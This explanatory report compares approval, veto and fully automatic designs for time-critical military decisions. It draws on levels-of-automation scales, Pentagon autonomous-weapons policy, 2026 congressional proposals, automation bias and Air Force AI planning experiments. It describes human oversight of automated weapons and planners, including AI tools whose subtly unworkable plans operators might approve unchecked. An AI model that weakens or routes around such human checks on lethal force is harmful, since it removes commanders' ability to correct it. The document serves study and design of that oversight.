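# Accept-or-reject interfaces and full automation in time-critical military decisions

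## What an accept-or-reject interface is, and the alternatives to it

An accept-or-reject interface is a display on which a machine presents a finished plan and a person accepts or rejects it. It suits military tasks in which events move faster than a person can plan, such as routing aircraft around a threat or assigning interceptors to incoming missiles. The person, often a pilot or an air-defence operator, may have only seconds to decide.

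In an approval design, which the research literature calls management by consent, the machine acts only after a person says yes. In a veto design, or management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. With automatic action, the machine acts without waiting, and a person may or may not be able to interrupt it. Approval and veto designs can use the same screen, including the map and buttons, but if nobody presses anything, the machine acts only in the veto design.

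### One encounter under each design

This example and its numbers are invented. A pilot in a single-seat fighter is directing four Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US military's term for uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly under the direction of a pilot in a crewed fighter. The autopilot is holding the planned route at 250 metres per second. An unmapped air-defence radar switches on, and the area its missiles can reach begins 5 kilometres ahead, or 20 seconds away. A turn tight enough to stay outside that area takes 6 seconds, which leaves a time budget of 14 seconds. This is the time between detecting an event and the last moment at which a response still works.

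The mission computer takes 2 seconds to work out a plan. Under this plan, the formation would swing north around the radar, one drone would go ahead to pinpoint the radar, another would jam it, and the other two would stay close to the fighter. The pilot, who is in the middle of a radio call, has 12 seconds left.

In an **approval design**, the computer shows the plan with an accept button and a reject button, then waits for the pilot to choose. If the pilot accepts at second 9, the autopilot turns and the drones take up their new tasks with 5 seconds to spare. If the pilot does nothing, the plan isn't carried out, and the formation stays on the old route and flies into missile range at second 20.

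In the **veto design**, the same plan appears with an 8-second countdown. If the pilot does nothing, the computer carries out the plan at second 10 and the formation stays clear. If the pilot rejects it, the old route stays in effect, and the pilot has the rest of the 14 seconds to find a better plan.

**Automatic action.** The aircraft starts to turn at second 2, and the pilot receives a message about what has changed. If the pilot does nothing, the formation stays clear by the widest margin of any option. A pilot who disagrees can cancel the turn only if the designers provided a way to do so. By then, one drone has left its position and another has begun to jam, revealing the formation to every listener in the area.

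The approval design looks worst in this example because the example assumes that the plan is good. If the radar signal came from a decoy, a pilot who doesn't respond does best under the approval design, because the old route was safe and the other designs pull the formation off its mission for nothing. Now suppose the radar signal is real, but a controller told the pilot a minute ago that friendly aircraft were moving into the airspace to the north, and nobody entered this in the computer. A pilot who doesn't respond then ends up in missile range under the approval design, and among friendly aircraft under the veto or automatic design. The result is good only if the pilot connects the radio call with the route on the screen, so much depends on whether people can do that in 12 seconds.

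### The ten-level scale

The standard way to compare these designs is the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. People at the time tended to describe a system as either automated or not, and the scale added levels in between. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, but carries nothing out. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

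The approval, veto and automatic designs begin at levels 5, 6 and 7. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave those levels the wording that most later writers use:

- Level 5, the approval design: the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
- Level 6, the veto design: it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
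- Level 7, automatic action: it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".

Levels 8 to 10 are automatic action too. They differ from level 7 in how much the person learns afterwards.

The scale describes who has the final say, but it leaves out much that a designer has to decide. Veto windows of 8 seconds and half a second both count as level 6, though no pilot could use the shorter one. Level 7 covers actions whether or not a person can interrupt them. The scale also gives no guidance on which level to choose, as critics have complained, but the 1978 report was not meant to provide any. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

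Shneiderman's more fundamental objection is that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation a loss of human control, and makes full automation look like the goal. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for human control and automation, so that a system can score high on both. The drone scene gives this some support. If the pilot could mark the northern airspace as closed before take-off, or with one gesture during the radio call, automatic action within those limits might leave the pilot with more real control than a hurried press of "accept" would. Levels 5, 6 and 7 still accurately describe who acts and when, but it is a mistake to treat level 7 as an upgrade of level 5.

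More recent scales also distinguish software that asks for approval from software that acts without it. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) grades the software that helps to run space missions. At Level 3, the software develops mission-level courses of action and presents them to people for approval. (In military usage, a course of action is a plan option that sets out which forces do what, where and when.) At Level 4, the software carries them out and reports the results. There is no veto level in between. Level 3 software needs approval for a mission plan but may act on its own plans for dealing with faults and risks without asking anyone, so the level number alone does not show which decisions come to a person.

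### Four stages of a decision

Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. They graded the level of automation separately for each function. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

In the approval version of the drone scene, gathering is almost fully automatic because the aircraft's receivers pick up the radar signal without help. Analysis is also almost fully automatic, with software identifying the type of radar and drawing the area its missiles can reach. Choosing is at level 5 because the computer drafts a plan and the pilot decides whether to accept it. Once the pilot accepts, execution is automatic again, and nobody steers the drones by hand. To turn this into a veto design or into automatic action, an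 engineer would need to change only the choosing stage.

Other combinations are also possible. A basic radar warning receiver gathers and analyses signals automatically and sounds a tone, but the pilot chooses a response and flies it. In the reverse arrangement, a ground observer reports the radar by voice, the pilot types in its position, and the computer plans and flies the detour. Calling both systems "half automated" would be accurate but unhelpful, because the first fails when the pilot is too slow to think of a response and the second fails when somebody mistypes a coordinate.

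An approval may cover little of this process, because the pilot says yes or no at the choosing stage, after the machine has gathered and analysed the data. If the software has mistaken a long-range radar for a short-range one, the proposed route will go around a circle that is too small, and a pilot who checks the route against that circle will find nothing wrong. The pilot can catch the error only with independent evidence about the radar, from the display or elsewhere.

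### In, on and out of the loop

Officers, manufacturers and journalists usually speak of a person "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop" rather than using numbered levels. *How automation and artificial intelligence can help warfighters in high-stress situations*, a Breaking Defense post sponsored by the design firm Teague, is a typical example. In it, a commander in the loop must opt in to a plan that the software proposes. With a fighter pilot on the loop, software starts manoeuvres and countermeasures against an incoming missile, and they go ahead unless the pilot vetoes them. Out of the loop means complete automation with no human approval.

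The Pentagon has its own categories for weapons, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, pairs "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one, and calls the match rough. Set side by side, the vocabularies line up like this:

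| Design | Level on the 1978 scale | Loop phrase | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5 | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | 6 | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Automatic action, interruptible | 7 | Usually "on the loop" | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Automatic action, not interruptible | 7 to 10 | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

"On the loop" therefore covers two designs that a pilot would experience very differently. The Department of Defense requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A countdown before launch meets that requirement, and a weapon that fires at once but lets the operator stop the rest of the engagement may also meet it. Only the countdown lets the operator prevent a mistake rather than limit its effects. Teague's missile example could describe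 either design, since the software "activates" the defence and the pilot may then override it.

"In the loop" has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't specify which part of the work the person does. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time its own shots, so long as an operator selects the target, which may be a group such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical example in Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. A person was in the loop, but the directive doesn't specify whether that person's approval extends to single tanks hiding in the same area. Any accept button raises a similar problem, because the situation may have changed between the pilot's approval of a plan and the machine's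 execution of it.

Companies also apply these phrases to products, although the phrases describe how a military chooses to use a product. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said an operator must make the final call on every engagement, which is an approval design. In this case the crews have more control than the marketing suggests. It would be worse if they had less, and that could easily happen. If only a procedure keeps a machine at level 5, a new procedure can move it to level 7 with no visible change to the hardware.

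The Teague post's claim that "out of the loop" automation is rare, especially in military settings, is doubtful. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security argues that it met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon.

None of the Pentagon's categories fits an accept-or-reject interface very well. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a plan that only reroutes unarmed drones, even if many lives depend on the route. Just Security points out that it is also unclear how the categories apply to AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so designers should check the definitions against the text in force. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise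 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every weapon it covers, which is one reason militaries ask for a person's approval.

### Mental load and automation bias

Two ideas from psychology help explain why an approval can fail even when the button works. The first is mental load, the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and working memory at a given moment. It rises and falls within minutes, and in the drone scene it peaks when the radar appears, just as the plan arrives. Automation can add to this load as well as reduce it. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and here the pilot no longer has to draft a route but has to check one. The veto design spares the pilot a button press but adds a countdown to watch. Automatic action requires nothing of the pilot in the moment, but afterwards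 the pilot has to work out where the drones have gone.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. A pilot shows this bias by pressing "accept" on a tidy northern route after hearing the call about friendly traffic to the north. If the last fifty plans were sound, the next one probably is too, and checking it takes seconds the pilot needs for flying, so accepting it unchecked isn't necessarily lazy. High mental load makes this shortcut more tempting.

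The bias is also harder to detect in a veto design, because a pilot who studied the plan and agreed with it leaves the same record as one who never looked at the screen. In an approval design, very fast acceptances in the log can be a sign that pilots are not reading the plans.

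## Why a person is asked to approve the machine's plan

Designers ask pilots to accept or reject plans that software has almost entirely settled, even though a pilot can press "accept" without reading the plan. They do this for four reasons, which people tend to treat as one: the pilot may have information the software lacks; the pilot may catch the software's errors; someone must hold authority over the action and answer for it; or a law, policy or contract requires a human decision. These reasons call for different screens and different amounts of time, so a design team that can't say which one applies will probably build the wrong interface.

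### Knowledge the machine lacks

The best reason to require approval is that the pilot may know something the computer doesn't. In the drone scene, the pilot heard the controller's call about friendly aircraft to the north, but the computer never received it, so even a flawless planner would have sent the formation the wrong way. This reason is also the easiest to test. The team lists the facts that a pilot is likely to have and the computer isn't, such as a spoken change to the rules of engagement or a wingman's fuel problem. If there are none, the reason doesn't apply. Otherwise, the team asks whether the pilot could connect each fact with the plan within the time budget.

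But people can't always use what they know when they need it. Olson (2001) calls such knowledge "inert knowledge" in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force review of research on transport aircraft. The crews it covers generally had more than 12 seconds to act, but pilots who had learned in training to program a holding pattern sometimes couldn't do it in flight, especially if they rarely had to. Pilots also make plans that leave out fuel or weather information they already have.

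A screen built for this reason should show the plan's assumptions in a form that the pilot can contradict, for example "northern corridor clear of friendly aircraft", and provide a quick way to enter the correction. With only a reject button, the computer records the refusal but not the reason, and its next plan may go through the same airspace. It would be better still if the pilot or the controller could enter the fact when the call comes in, before any plan exists. Each fact entered this way weakens the case for requiring a person's approval, which designers should welcome.

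### Catching the machine's errors

Human approval catches errors only where the person's mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 100 plans, 10 are bad. In 8 of these, the software has misidentified a radar, and the map the pilot uses to check the plan contains the same mistake. The other 2 are visibly wrong, perhaps because the route crosses a town the pilot has orders to avoid. A pilot who reads every plan with perfect care rejects those 2. The catch rate, or the share of bad plans rejected, is 20 percent, and more care won't raise it because the evidence isn't on the screen. If the pilot also rejects 6 of the 90 good plans, which are false rejections, approval has stopped 2 bad plans and 6 good ones.

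Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. Approval pays when

p × c × B > (1 − p) × f × G + D

Here p is the share of plans that are bad, c is the catch rate and f is the share of good plans that the pilot rejects. B is the average harm from carrying out a bad plan, G is the average harm from losing a good one, and D is the average harm from the delay that approval adds to each plan. If the delay does no harm, approval in the example is worthwhile only if carrying out a bad plan does more than three times as much harm as losing a good one. Shooting at an airliner easily does that much harm, but an unnecessary detour may not.

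In the example, if another aircraft supplies an independent reading of the radar that exposes 5 of the 8 hidden errors, the pilot stops 7 bad plans while still rejecting 6 good ones. Approval is then worthwhile even if accepting a bad plan does no more harm than rejecting a good one. If instead the display stays as it was and the planner improves until only 1 plan in 100 is bad, the pilot has fewer bad plans to catch. At the original catch and false rejection rates, accepting a bad plan would have to do 33 times as much harm as rejecting a good one for approval to be worthwhile. A better planner therefore weakens this reason for asking a person to approve plans, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

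In experiments under time pressure, people catch fewer errors than that perfectly careful pilot would, even when the evidence is on the screen. Olson explains some of the reasons. Pilots in highly automated cockpits stop scanning all their instruments and look mainly for signs that the system is doing what they expect. Some flight computers delete every altitude restriction when the crew changes the landing runway, and crews often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

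The screen should highlight where the machine is likely to be wrong and show evidence that the machine didn't use. The designer should also consider whether a person should do the checking. A second program that uses a different sensor can compare the radar's identification with the first program's answer in milliseconds, so the pilot needs to see only the disagreements.

### Authority and blame

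Politicians mostly defend human approval by appealing to responsibility. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about AI in national security, the White House promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The same week, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asking Congress to give service members "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

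A commander who sends out a weapon with fixed limits on where, when and at what it may fire can be held responsible for the result without approving each shot. But it isn't fair to hold the commander responsible for a result that nobody could have foreseen from those limits. Designers should therefore judge a system by whether the person who will be held responsible for an action had a real choice about it. That person needs enough time, an understandable account of what the machine is going to do, and a workable alternative.

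An accept-or-reject interface often fails on the last of these. In the drone scene, a pilot who rejects the northern route at second 9 has 5 seconds to think of another route and start flying it. The pilot has formal authority over the plan, but the computer has produced the only usable option. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), the engineer and psychologist David Woods described this as a double bind of responsibility and authority, in which the person is responsible for the outcome while the machine effectively makes the decision. The person can escape the bind without judging the plan, either by accepting everything or by ignoring the machine.

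The problem is worse when the person can't override the machine. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally engaged the mode that makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The pilots pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. Olson recounts that the autopilot of that time didn't let pilots override it by pushing against the controls, and that the crew never worked out what was wrong. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Olson concludes that if people can't override a system after it starts, they or its designers have to understand in advance what each choice will set in motion. The same applies when a pilot accepts a plan that can't be cancelled.

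In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person who had only limited control over a system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She called this a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, leaving a surprised crew to fly an aircraft they no longer understood. Public accounts concentrated on the crew's mistakes.

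Those mistakes were real, and Elish doesn't deny them. The argument is about how blame is shared, and two historical cases can't show how often people share it unfairly. The same dispute has arisen over other accidents, such as the crash of an Airbus A320 during a demonstration flight in France in 1988. Olson attributes the crash to flight limits built into the aircraft, which the pilot didn't understand and couldn't override. French investigators emphasised that the crew had flown too low and too slowly and had added power too late, and a court convicted the captain.

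An accept button can easily create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, because it records who accepted the plan and when. The log shows that the pilot accepted at second 9, but it may not show what was on the screen or which alternatives the pilot had. If the approval is there for accountability, the system should record those things too. It should also record who set the limits, who chose the length of the countdown and who approved the software for use, because a general who allowed 12 seconds for the decision bears more responsibility than the pilot who had to make it in that time.

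Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that no operator should be "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations". The group also reports a poll in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". The poll is good evidence that the public wants a person involved, but it doesn't help a designer choose between having a person approve each shot and having a person set the limits, since neither leaves the decision entirely to AI.

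### What law and policy require

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every engagement. The main document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reads this as requiring people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not as requiring manual control. Under this reading, a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon may then let it operate by itself.

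The approvals the directive requires come from senior officials and cover a type of weapon rather than each plan made during a mission. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A similar group has to approve it again before the military uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

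The 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior reviews if they defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends too many missiles or drones at once for the defenders to deal with one at a time. The exemption covers weapons that fire at objects such as incoming missiles, but not weapons that select people as targets. It also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels deployed on operations. The operator must be able to stop the engagement but doesn't have to start it, so the directive allows a veto design or interruptible automatic action where an approval would take too long.

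Under one rule, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not select and engage new targets by itself. A drone under this rule has to treat the lack of a reply as a rejection, at least when the next step is an attack. It may still turn for home or dodge a missile without approval.

The version of the directive described here took effect on 25 January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and replaced one from 2012. A Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy hadn't changed radically, but saw this as a failing because the directive still didn't adequately address the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

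President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days to rewrite the 2023 text, so a replacement was due by 3 September. The 2023 text was still current when *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the order that summer.

Congress has meanwhile tried to put some of this into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a detailed framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. It included a provision from Kelly, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. By Liang's account, the systems it covers would have to:

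- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an action
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

None of these requires approval in advance, so a veto design could meet all four, as could automatic action that a person can interrupt. The record-keeping rule would help an operator blamed for a bad plan. The draft also called for a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually provide combat data on how well human checks work. It was stricter on nuclear weapons, banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

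The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. It required procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. That wording is useful to designers because different people may do the three jobs, and perhaps only one of them is looking at the screen.

The Senate framework was still not law in early December. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared the Senate committee. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December with a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. No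 section heading in its first two parts, on procurement and research, matches the Senate framework. General policy provisions usually come later in these bills, so the negotiators may still have kept it.

Contracts can also require a human decision. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. An approval step that exists only because of a supplier's terms may disappear with the next contract. If the step exists only because of a rule, the team should still work out what the rule is meant to achieve, since an approval button may meet the legal requirement without helping the pilot.

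### The case against approval

The simplest objection is that approval takes time. In the drone scene, automatic action starts the turn at second 2, and the pilot who accepts at second 9 starts it 7 seconds later. At 250 metres per second, the formation has flown 1.75 kilometres closer to the missiles. The delay is a much bigger problem against several threats at once. If 10 missiles arrive together, leaving 20 seconds to respond, and a person needs 4 seconds to approve each shot, only 5 shots can be approved and half the missiles get through, even if nobody makes a mistake.

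People also introduce errors. In January 1992, the crew of an A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to set a descent angle of about 3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Olson found opportunities for error in every part of a pilot's work with automation, from planning and giving instructions to monitoring and intervening. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, begins its list of causes of weapon failure with "human error, human-machine interaction failures".

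These cases support full automation less than they seem to. The crews at Nagoya and Strasbourg misunderstood what the automation was doing; they were not rejecting a sound plan. That danger exists in any design that leaves a person partly in charge. It is a good argument against having someone approve plans they only partly understand, and it favours either a much better display or no approval at all. Olson, who drew attention to these errors, argued for better design, procedures and training together. In a separate survey, airline pilots mostly preferred to keep their right of approval, but that preference isn't evidence that they use it well.

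The argument from competition is harder to answer. An opponent whose machines act without waiting for approval can act first in every exchange and learn how long the other side's approvals take. It can then send decoys to occupy the approver and time the real attack for when the approver is busiest. A human check that works perfectly in peacetime then gives the enemy a predictable delay to exploit. Keeping the check could lead to the deaths of the crews it is supposed to protect, and a commander would have to answer for those deaths as well.

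Hegseth is the most prominent advocate of speed. In the January 2026 memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, he wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The memo concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts AI and doesn't set rules for individual engagements, but the same reasoning applied in the cockpit would lead to automatic action.

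The argument for full automation based on speed tends to leave out that automation also speeds up mistakes. Decoys that overload a human approver can also trick an automatic system into firing, and it will waste its missiles or hit the wrong aircraft faster than anyone can intervene. The argument is strongest when there is too little time for a person to react, the target is easy to identify and doing nothing means being hit. A missile diving at a ship meets these conditions, and the directive has allowed for such cases since 2012. An attack on a suspected missile launcher that may or may not be about to fire doesn't meet them. Waiting a few more seconds may do little harm in that case, and a mistaken strike can't be undone.

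### From Pilot's Associate to AI-flown fighters

Designers were already seeking a compromise between these positions in 1986, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Pilot's Associate, a programme to build a software assistant for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas linked several expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. One assessed threats, another monitored the aircraft's condition, others planned the mission and its tactics, and an interface program decided what to show the pilot. The programme ran into the early 1990s, and the teams demonstrated their work in simulators. The US Army then developed the idea for helicopters in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

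The pilot was supposed to stay in charge, but approving every step would have taken more effort than the assistant saved. One answer was to let the software infer the pilot's intentions from their actions. If the pilot began to fly a proposed manoeuvre, the software could treat this as acceptance without waiting for a button press. This inference could be wrong, because the pilot might have begun the same manoeuvre for another reason.

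The other answer was to let pilots approve some kinds of plan in advance, so that the software could carry them out without asking again. The software then acts automatically, but the pilot has still made a decision, with time to think. In the drone scene, a pilot might authorise any turn away from a new radar that stays out of closed airspace, but require individual approval for jamming because it reveals the formation.

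Advance approval answers much of the objection about time, and it works well for assigning responsibility if the limits are clear. It is less useful when new information arrives later, such as the radio call about friendly traffic. The pilot needs a quick way to withdraw or narrow the permission, and the screen has to show which permissions are active. The machine also has to recognise reliably when a situation falls within them. "Turn away from a new radar" is a usable rule only if the software can distinguish a new radar from a decoy, or if turning away from a decoy does little harm.

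In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing tested a different division of authority in a real fighter. Helsing's Centaur software controlled a Gripen E during three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with a pilot on board. Centaur flew the manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles, and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight it flew against a real Gripen D. The pilot decided whether to shoot, but the software controlled the flying automatically. Requiring the pilot to approve each turn would have made the aircraft far too slow.

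Centaur's flying was not fully separate from the pilot's decision, because its manoeuvres put the aircraft in the position from which the pilot had to decide. They could determine which target came into range first and how long the chance to shoot lasted. A pilot who follows a cue needs to know why the target is hostile, and a well-flown approach isn't evidence of that. The flights showed that the software could fly such an engagement with a pilot making the final decision, but they didn't test whether the pilot would refuse a bad cue.

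*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 an experimental US Air Force F-16 under AI control carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. A newer programme, VENOM, adds equipment to F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that these aircraft began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026 to check that everything worked. An AI agent took control in the air about a month later.

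Pilots sit in the cockpit on the VENOM flights and monitor the agents to make sure each flight meets its test objectives. This is supervision of automatic action, since nobody accepts or rejects each manoeuvre. Supervision makes sense for a pilot who knows the test plan and has little else to do, but a combat pilot directing four drones would also have to evade radar and answer the radio.

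## Dividing the work to reduce the pilot's mental load

A pilot in that position has more to do than one person can attend to. The usual case for an accept-or-reject interface starts from that problem and runs in four steps:

1. A person can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. Searching for options and calculating their effects on fuel, timing and exposure to missiles use up much of that attention.
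3. Software can do both in seconds without any help from the pilot.
4. Software should therefore search and calculate, and leave the pilot a simple choice.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Olson cites a review that found that people deciding under time pressure use less of the available information, rely more on the sources they think most important, and stick to one strategy. Under very heavy load, attention can narrow to a few conspicuous signs, an effect psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 became so absorbed in a burned-out landing-gear light that they didn't notice the aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. A pilot working out a detour by hand could miss a radio call in the same way.

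Step 4 is weaker because a simple choice can still be hard to judge. Pressing "accept" takes a moment, but to know whether the northern route is any good, the pilot may have to repeat part of the search the software has just done. The more of this checking the pilot has to do, the less the software reduces the mental load.

### Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. He then applied the point to pilots who will direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). Software will have to turn data from many sensors into advice for one person about where to point and what to shoot. Cropsey said this person should face "a relatively simple set of decisions",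 and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is very complex inside but turns on at a touch.

The comparison with a phone works for the controls but not for judging a plan. A phone's user can tell at once whether it has come on, but a pilot can't tell whether a plan for four drones is good until the drones have flown it, and by then it may be too late to change.

The pilot's load also depends on the number of drones. Trevithick writes that proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The service wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032, and F-22 pilots are due to be the first to direct them from the air. One has already directed an FQ-44. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the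 drone high-level directives. Such directives spare the pilot the steering, but a flight with one drone can't show how the load grows with three or eight.

### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the Air Force tested this division of work on the ground in three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, and the Air Force compared results with and without the tools. Battle managers sit at consoles and usually have minutes to decide, so the experiments are better evidence of who should do which work than of what a pilot can manage in 12 seconds.

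DASH-1 took place in April and involved four companies, a military software team, and battle managers from the US and Canada. The task was to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as a target to strike or people to rescue. The battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions while making about as many errors as people did. The battle managers always used their usual tools first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

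In DASH-2, held in July, six companies and a military team worked on choosing the best weapon system to destroy an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the best-known result, which Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, gave to reporters. Staff made 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes, and software made 10 in about 8 seconds. The software was about 120 times as fast in elapsed time, or about 400 times as fast per plan.

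Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example in which the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The aircraft, weapon and target would look reasonable on a screen, so a person would have to think of the weather to see the problem. Thinking of everything that might matter is the kind of work the software was supposed to take over.

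Col. John Ohlund, who directed the team, gave a more favourable account in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the software sped up the work sixteen-fold, far below the 120-fold that follows from Claude's figures, and that its error rate was similar to people's. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were sound, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Claude and Ohlund can both be right about the errors, because software that errs as often as people do but works much faster will produce many more unusable plans.

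Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. Nobody can read 300 plans at a pace of roughly three minutes per problem, so the tools ranked their suggestions, often with reasons. A battle manager who looked only at the top few was trusting the software to have put the right ones there.

DASH-3 followed in September, with six companies, a military team, and operators from the US, Canada and the UK. Participants had to produce fuller courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19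 minutes.

The Air Force judged viability itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, so it graded an experiment it had designed and run, on tools it might buy. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The 97 percent figure is also the best tool's result, so it is a poor guide to how a typical tool would perform.

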